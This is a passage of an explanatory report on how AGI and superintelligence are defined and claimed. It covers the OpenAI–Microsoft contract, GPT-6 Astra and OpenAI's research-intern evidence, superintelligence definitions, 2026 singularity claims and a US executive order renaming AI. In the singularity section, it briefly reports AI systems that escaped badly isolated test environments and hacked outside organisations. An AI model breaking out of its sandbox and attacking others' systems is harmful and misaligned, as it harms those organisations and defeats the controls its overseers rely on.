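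The April terms were in force in September 2026. Under the published terms, an OpenAI executive could therefore announce AGI without changing what OpenAI owed Microsoft or what Microsoft could use. Exame suggests that the concept now matters between the two companies almost only as narrative. There is little evidence that this made OpenAI's executives more willing to claim AGI, since Nvidia's Huang made the same claim that month and the clause had never applied to his company.

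### What the dates gave the companies and what they cost

Fixed dates made the contract more predictable. Microsoft can plan products around OpenAI's models through 2032 without the risk of losing them to an AGI declaration, and OpenAI knows the most it will have to pay. Neither company has to argue about what AGI means, and a court can confirm that a date has passed without expert witnesses. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* criticizes the old test as neither concrete nor easy to observe.

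The companies may have dropped the AGI clause for business reasons rather than because they had given up on defining AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell AI products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach the Azure contract. If so, the end of the clause may have been a by-product of a dispute about cloud computing. Exame links the new terms to OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing, and an analyst whom Foley quotes thinks they will help distract regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft. These are outsiders' inferences about motive, and the companies' own explanation, that they wanted flexibility and certainty, is too general to confirm them or rule them out.

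The drawback is that the terms no longer adjust if AGI comes early or late. If OpenAI builds a system in 2027 that outperforms people at nearly all paid work, Microsoft will have a licence to it through 2032, although the 2019 terms would have given it none. OpenAI presumably excluded AGI from the original licence to keep its most powerful technology under the nonprofit's control, since it described its for-profit arm as legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Most of that protection had already ended in October 2025, when the companies extended the licence to models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the summary didn't specify.

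If progress stalls instead, the fixed dates benefit OpenAI. Under the October terms, it might have shared revenue with Microsoft for decades before the panel accepted a system as AGI. Now the payments stop after 2030 and the licence ends after 2032, even if the models have not improved since 2026.

The cap keeps some connection to how good the technology is, because if better models bring in more revenue, OpenAI will reach $38 billion and stop paying sooner. PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028, two years before the published end date. Like the old $100 billion criterion, the cap is a threshold in dollars, but it is based on actual payments rather than profits that a system might be able to earn.

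The companies can also change the dates. The October agreement lasted six months, and they could renegotiate the current one if a far more capable system arrived. But both would have to agree, and the company benefiting from the existing terms could refuse or ask for something in return. An AGI trigger would have changed the terms without a new negotiation, provided the companies could agree that it had been met.

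## September 2026: OpenAI's claims of AGI and of an automated research intern

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman was asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal for which it had set a deadline. The intern claim is narrower than the AGI claim and much easier to examine, although OpenAI holds nearly all of the evidence for it.

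### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman hedged his claim. At the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when reporters asked whether Astra could mark its arrival, he said "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He told them to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, but added, "I think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) takes these remarks from the Washington Post. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't mention AGI.

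Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among "the previous model", Astra and "the next model". He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but said it hadn't happened like that at all.

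Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when the interviewer, asking about memory, suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training. He considered the mechanism a detail as long as the system could learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, even by writing notes to itself. Hendrycks and colleagues would call such notes a workaround. Brockman didn't specify how much a system has to learn, or how reliably.

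On 6 September, Huang wrote on X, without his earlier hedges, that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to a description of Abilene, Texas, as "the birthplace of AGI" by the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia supplied the chips for that data centre and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to want a test that somebody else can apply, though it doesn't make him wrong.

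In a March interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Huang had offered the creation of a billion-dollar company as a test for AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts his September post as his third declaration that AGI has arrived and notes that it didn't mention that test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically pass, but that this is "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business.

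Academics had made a more careful case for the same conclusion in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment in Nature, argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. That is a fair reply to critics who demand an AI that never makes mistakes, but it is less convincing against those who point to abilities that nearly everyone has and AI lacks, such as remembering last week's conversations without notes. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted Huang's March claim with recent research papers that concluded AGI had not been achieved.

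### Astra and the published tests

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, and cautioned that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The tests include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person; the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design; and Nilsson's employment test. For the first two, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models because there was none for Astra.

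Astra's benchmark results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. These scores don't compare Astra with people, so they don't show whether it does better than a professional or a typical adult, which is the standard in most definitions of AGI.

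AGI Society also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it is not evidence that Astra could have produced it.

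#### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

The most specific test in the comparison is a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and says that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Brundage bet that AI would do eight by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. If not, Brundage donates $20,000 to one Marcus picks.

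| Whose ability the task requires | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write a short biography or obituary without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
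| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

A panel of judges decides the bet. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources (about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort). The judges can also give credit for a task that is clearly feasible but nobody has bothered to attempt.

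The first two levels have only six tasks, so a system that did all of them would still need to do two of the four hardest. Translating proofs looks the most achievable of the four, given OpenAI's account of what Astra did with the Navier–Stokes proof. But the system would have to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries. It would also have to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery.

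Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that independent critics keep making the criteria harder to meet. The complaint is reasonable against anyone who treats failure on the list as proof that a system isn't AGI, but Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success would be strong evidence of AGI. Roytburg describes the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues concrete, but the bet came ten months before their paper, and very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

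The four tasks for ordinary adults are more informative about Astra than the prizes are. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that it could do the video-game task, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and wait for the player to move. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, set an even lower bar in Information Age. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not the claim that it matches most of them.

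### One claim under six approaches

People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) demonstrates this with a simplified claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper groups definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement and checks whether the claim holds under each group.

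| Approach | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well a system does tasks | Can be certified |
| Capability ontology | Where a system falls in a classification of capabilities | Not certified |
| Psychometric | A profile of abilities, as in the AGI Score | Not certified |
| Skill acquisition | How efficiently a system learns, as in Chollet's definition | Not certified |
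| Economic | Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Deflationary | Nothing, because it rejects a yes-or-no category | None |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts don't apply to Astra. The skill-acquisition verdict would be the first to reconsider, because the paper cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and systems have since improved greatly on the ARC-AGI series. The economic verdict would be harder to change, because a better model doesn't supply the missing evidence about jobs.

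The analysis also finds that the claim's requirement is easier to meet than its label implies. A system that beats well-educated adults on 60 tasks out of 100 beats them on "many", but calling it the equal of a well-educated adult suggests that it can also do the other 40. Someone can defend the claim by pointing to the word "many" and then draw conclusions that would be justified only if the system were the equal of a well-educated adult.

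Aguilera Briones adds an audit of who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who checks it from outside and who may revise it. Huang's case had no definition to audit. Brockman's is less clear. The Next Web says he used OpenAI's own definition, systems generally smarter than humans, while AGI Society found that he gave none. His reported remarks don't include that definition, and leaving the decision "up to the reader" suggests that he wasn't applying a particular one.

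### What investors expected

Financial markets are a rough outside check on claims that AI is about to transform the economy. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, but share prices reflect many other things. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real (after-inflation) interest rates are a clearer signal. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates. If investors expected the growth of 10% or more that some AI executives talk about, real rates would be near 10%.

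Interest rates were nowhere near that, and Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cited work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. He takes this to mean that the releases have tended to disappoint investors. But interest rates can't show whether Astra is AGI, because investors might believe that a system matches people at most tasks and still expect firms to take decades to use it.

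### The research intern and its deadline

OpenAI's second announcement came on the same day as Huang's post. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

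In October 2025, Sam Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that would handle work that takes a person a few days.

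The September definition includes the phrase "under human direction" but not the word "autonomous." Whether the two descriptions are compatible depends largely on how often a person has to intervene. They are compatible if a person assigns the task and the system does the rest, but not if the person has to keep correcting it.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was spending more than $600 a day on them at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

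These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. eWeek similarly says the 3.1 figure describes how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers it could replace. OpenAI also counts managers and people who build research infrastructure as researchers.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown in the meantime. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote, which fits the definition of an intern as someone whose work other people plan.

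### How often the intern succeeded

Success on assigned tasks is better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier on researchers' sessions with coding agents to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. In the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

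So fewer than half of the successes at that length were unaided. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 35% without help. An intervention might be a brief clarification or a rescue from a serious mistake, and both count the same in the figure. Either way, a supervisor who has to step in on most successful tasks can't assign the work and come back when it is finished.

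The length of the tasks is a bigger problem for the claim. The intervention figure covers tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day, while the definition includes tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, and OpenAI says the need for steering grows with complexity. The figure is therefore probably too favourable as a guide to the multi-day work that makes the goal impressive.

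The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew the reported success rate. Suppose researchers assign 100 tasks and the classifier can determine the outcome of 60, of which 45 succeeded. The reported success rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 85%, if they all succeeded. Research produces many ambiguous results, so the excluded tasks may well differ from those that are easy to grade.

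Researchers presumably learned over those seven months which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, which might explain part of the rise in success. OpenAI corrects for some of this by comparing tasks of similar length, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. However, researchers also delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on, which would tend to lower the success rate. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

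None of this shows that OpenAI missed its goal. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on interventions, so a system that completed a fifth of its multi-day tasks with frequent help might still count as one that "can" do them. OpenAI set the goal, measured the result and announced the success, and it describes no outside audit. It calls its methods preliminary. It also wants governments to require AI companies to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, the same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules.

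### Anthropic's measure and an outside test

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that the share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. This was also a self-assessment, with Anthropic's own models rating the work. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

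The rapid rise is consistent with the lack of a doubling. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the formula for the software team in the section on economic tests gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. OpenAI expects the same kind of limit, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time. It believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research but doesn't estimate by how much.

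The two companies' numbers can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's 3.1 workdays measure running time, while Anthropic's 26% is a judgement about who was in charge of the work. A laboratory whose agents ran constantly on small jobs that people had planned could score high on OpenAI's measure and low on Anthropic's.

Researchers outside OpenAI have tested agents on the harder, open-ended part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and they don't contradict OpenAI's claim, since an intern only has to do well-defined tasks. They do suggest a large gap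 between completing such tasks and conducting open-ended research.

### Which parts could be shown false

No test result could refute "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman's remark about "most people's AGI threshold" is easier to check, because researchers could survey people on what they would require of AGI and then test whether Astra or its successor meets the requirements most of them chose. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is arguably the "next model" he had in mind, so researchers could do this now.

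Only the hardware claims in Huang's post can be checked. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming online next. His wording could also mean 100,000 racks of 72 chips each, though The Next Web considers that very unlikely. His claim about AGI could be checked too if he still defined AGI by the billion-dollar company, but he didn't say that he did.

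OpenAI's intern claim could be disproved, but only with data or access that the company controls. OpenAI could publish success and intervention rates for tasks of two to five days, including the uncertain cases. A better test would be for outside researchers to choose well-defined tasks in advance, set a pass rate and a limit on human help, and let the system try them. If the system failed nearly all of the multi-day tasks, the claim would be wrong on any sensible reading of "can carry out".

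OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Pachocki's version, as Heaven describes it, is "a whole research lab in a data center". Neither description specifies how original the research must be or which decisions people would still make. If OpenAI leaves those questions open until 2028, it will again be able to choose the standard when it announces the result.

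## Superintelligence: definitions, measures and claims of arrival

Pachocki's goal for 2028, a research lab inside a data centre, is closer to most definitions of superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI, because the lab would do the work of many people at once. Definitions of superintelligence often leave it unclear whether AI has to outperform each person individually or all people working together. In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman claimed that the "singularity", a related but different idea, had already arrived. That September, the US government made "Super Intelligence" its official name for all AI.

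### Better than anyone, or better than everyone together

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design an even better one, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

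The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the modern term in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and described three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
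- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system, including today's companies and scientific communities.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

Quality is the hardest to test. It seems to be more than speed and memory, although a sceptic could disagree because a patient student can eventually follow an expert's reasoning. A chimpanzee would not learn calculus however long it had, and there is no obvious reason why human minds should be free of such limits.

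Two later definitions differ in how far AI must surpass people. The top level of DeepMind's 2023 scale requires a general system to outperform 100% of people, by any margin. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

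| Definition | What AI has to exceed | By how much | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person | Far | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Bostrom's collective form | Any existing cognitive system | Vastly | Many very general domains |
| DeepMind's top level, 2023 | Every person | Any margin | Most cognitive tasks |
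| Statement, October 2025 | "All humans" | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks |

Beating everyone together is at least as hard as beating any one person, because a well-organised group can always let its best member do the work. How much harder it is depends on the task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet, so adding people doesn't help much in chess. Designing an airliner, however, takes thousands of specialists. A machine that was slightly better than each of them at that person's own job, but worked at human speed, would still take far longer than the team.

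This distinction weakens Good's argument. Thousands of people design today's AI systems, so a machine that beats the best individual designer might not improve AI any faster than they do. It would need to be much better or faster than that designer, or many copies of it would need to run at once. Good's definition may require this much, since it uses the word "far", but DeepMind's top level doesn't.

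In the Statement, "all humans" most naturally means each person individually, which would make the ban apply earlier than if it meant humanity as a whole. Either way, the ban covers development but the definition describes a finished system, so a regulator would have to judge in advance what a planned system could do.

### A formula that leaves people out

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without comparing machines with people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they scored an agent by how well it does across every environment a computer could simulate:

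Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing actions from what it has seen so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
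- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that does well only in complicated environments therefore scores low, but so does one that has memorised a few simple games, because there are so many other environments.

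Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K(μ), a computer would have to check whether any shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. The sum also has infinitely many terms. K depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can give almost any agent a near-perfect score or a very low one.

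Legg and Joel Veness built a practical approximation in 2011, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated environments as random programs in a very simple language, with short programs coming up more often, so they did not need to calculate K. They then ran each agent in these environments for a fixed number of steps and averaged its rewards. Simple learning programs scored higher than random behaviour, and a more sophisticated planner scored highest, as expected.

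A related test did less well in 2011, when Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave it to people and to Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm. The two performed about equally, although people are obviously more capable, so the test was missing most of what makes them so. Random environments have little of the structure that people are good at using, such as objects, language and other minds. ARC-AGI-3's games, by contrast, are built around objects and goals that people can understand.

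The formula has no human standard, so its scale doesn't stop at the best person and can describe a machine far beyond people. For the same reason, no value of Υ marks where superintelligence begins.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a scale with definite levels for AI, modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they could use. The scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory and economic output, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean. A separate coefficient, κ (kappa), measures how much a system's ability grows for each unit of resources it spends on its own initiative. AGI is the fourth level and superintelligence, defined as being better than people at any task, is the fifth.

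Chojecki also offers a proof that a system at the third level will reach the fifth if it improves itself fast enough. The result applies only if real systems can keep up the required rate, which a proof can't establish, and his experiments use synthetic data. His sequel, *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, likens the fourth level to "superintelligent" performance, which blurs the distinction he had drawn. Each axis also has a maximum score of 1, which a system might reach by matching a team of experts, so the scores can't show how far a system exceeds the experts.

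### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Another approach is to define AI by the total work it could do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and wrote instead about "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks, using everything available to a person at a computer. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

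This definition combines all three of Bostrom's forms. Each copy is faster than a person and as good as the best people, and the copies can work together. Whether a model qualifies also depends on the available computing power. The same model would qualify with a million copies running, but not if its owner could run only ten.

Multiplying the number of AI copies by their speed relative to a human worker gives a number of worker-equivalents. Suppose an institute of 1,000 scientists takes 100 days to produce a result, with 80 days spent on reading, planning and analysis, then 20 on running experiments on shared equipment. The institute replaces them with 10,000 copies of an AI that is as good as they are and 20 times as fast. These copies amount to 200,000 worker-equivalents, 200 times the old workforce.

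If the desk work divides perfectly among the copies, it now takes 0.4 days. But the experiments still take 20 days, because the copies share the same equipment. The table shows how many scientists working the old way would match the institute's output.

| Workforce | Worker-equivalents | Days per result | Output, in scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scientists | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 AI copies | 200,000 | 20.4 | 4,900 |
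| 100,000 AI copies | 2,000,000 | 20.04 | 4,990 |
| 10,000 AI copies that design experiments needing half the equipment time | 200,000 | 10.4 | 9,600 |

Adding 90,000 copies of the AI raises output by less than 2%, while designing better experiments nearly doubles it. Past a certain point, the quality of the AI's ideas matters much more than the number of copies, at least where the work depends on the physical world.

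Running more copies of a model isn't equivalent to running it faster. If a proof would take one mathematician 20 years because each idea depends on the one before, a copy at 20 times human speed could finish it in a year. But 200,000 copies at human speed might still need 20 years, despite their far greater combined capacity. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

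Amodei listed slow experiments, missing data and human institutions among the limits on powerful AI, and guessed that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That would be about a tenfold acceleration from a workforce equivalent to at least ten million people. An output-based definition should therefore specify whether it counts the work AI could do in principle or the results it achieves.

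### How a singularity differs from superintelligence

Superintelligence, a property of an AI system, differs from a singularity, which is an event. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* traces the idea of a singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and describes it as a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological change. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 essay, where he said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

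Good's intelligence explosion is the usual link between superintelligence and the singularity, but either could occur without the other. A company might build a superintelligent system and let it answer only a few questions a day, with little effect on the pace of technology. Millions of AI researchers no better than good human ones might speed up progress until nobody could keep up with it. Bostrom might call that workforce a collective superintelligence, but none of its members would meet Good's definition.

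The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it refers to a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches such a point. If a measure of AI ability doubles every year, it will gain as much in the next year as in its whole history, but the same was true ten years ago. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that the future looks "impossibly steep" from anywhere on such a curve, so feeling that we are at a turning point is poor evidence that we are.

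A mathematical singularity requires doublings to speed up. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Limits on chips and electricity would stop this well before infinity, but a doubling time that keeps shrinking would be much better evidence of an approaching singularity than any single achievement.

### The claims of summer 2026

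According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Demis Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Musk then wrote on X that the singularity had arrived, and Altman made a similar claim a few weeks later. Hassabis's wording is weaker because it implies that the singularity has not yet arrived and might not. Altman had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

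Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. Both are impressive, but skilled people also do both, so neither shows that AI exceeds everyone at nearly everything. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the hacks on badly isolated test environments and saw no evidence of superintelligence. Poor isolation explains how the systems got out, but it is a weaker explanation of what they managed to do afterwards. Still, he is right that a successful break-in is little evidence of a singularity, which would require progress that humans can no longer predict or control.

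Bostrom's reply was more sympathetic. He compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person can pass the point of no return without noticing. He saw the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but thought that current systems could not keep learning. He said that using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it's "always their first day at the job".

The black hole comparison supports Musk's and Altman's claims less than it might seem to. If nobody can feel the crossing, life seeming normal doesn't refute their claims, but strange events don't support them either. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

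Gary Marcus wrote that the chief executives shouldn't be taken seriously because "none of them has actually defined what they mean", and doubted that a singularity would come this decade. As evidence, he cited employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. That is better evidence against an economic transformation than against rapid self-improvement. He also argued that people can still switch AI off if they want to, and that greed is the main reason they don't. Their ability to switch it off is more relevant to the singularity, because most definitions of it include losing control.

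The measurements available that autumn didn't support the stronger claims. If AI research had entered a runaway cycle, AI companies should have been the first to see their work speed up sharply, but Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order's definition does not state that superintelligence has arrived, although the title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) sounds like a declaration that it has, saying that Trump "Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence".

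The executive order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes that older definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The definition has no comparison group or threshold, so a program that recommends films counts. Under this definition, the October 2025 Statement would call for a ban on developing nearly all AI.

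The order justifies the new name by saying that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the field was named 70 years earlier. This compares AI with old expectations instead of with people, and those expectations were high, as Minsky's 1970 forecast of a machine with broad human abilities shows.

Trump's stated reason for the change was that "the word super is the best word of all", IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it a rebranding that uses "an existing term of art".

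On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The passages quoted by IANS and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contain no definition of Super Intelligence. The commitments in them apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", whether or not those models outperform people at any task. The executive order's definition doesn't automatically apply to the accord, because it holds only "for purposes of this order", and the order doesn't mention the accord, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out.

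The government could still adopt a more demanding definition. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legislative definition that reflects the new capabilities the order describes. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that only Congress can change the definition in existing law and that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public. If Congress replaced the old definition with a narrow one, laws that now cover ordinary AI might stop applying to it, but a broad one would leave the term as uninformative as it is now.

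In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On the Saturday after Thanksgiving, he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, and that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge. Such a rule might require a company to tell investors that it uses "super intelligence" even if its only AI system is a chatbot that answers billing questions.

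## Surveys and prediction platforms: how the question's wording moves the date

Most of the predicted dates in the earlier sections came from executives speaking for themselves. Surveys and prediction platforms combine many people's judgements into one date, which limits any one person's influence, but the date still depends heavily on how the question is worded. The medians available in autumn 2026 ranged from September 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread exists because different people answered each question, but much of it comes from differences in what they were asked to imagine.

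### From many answers to one year

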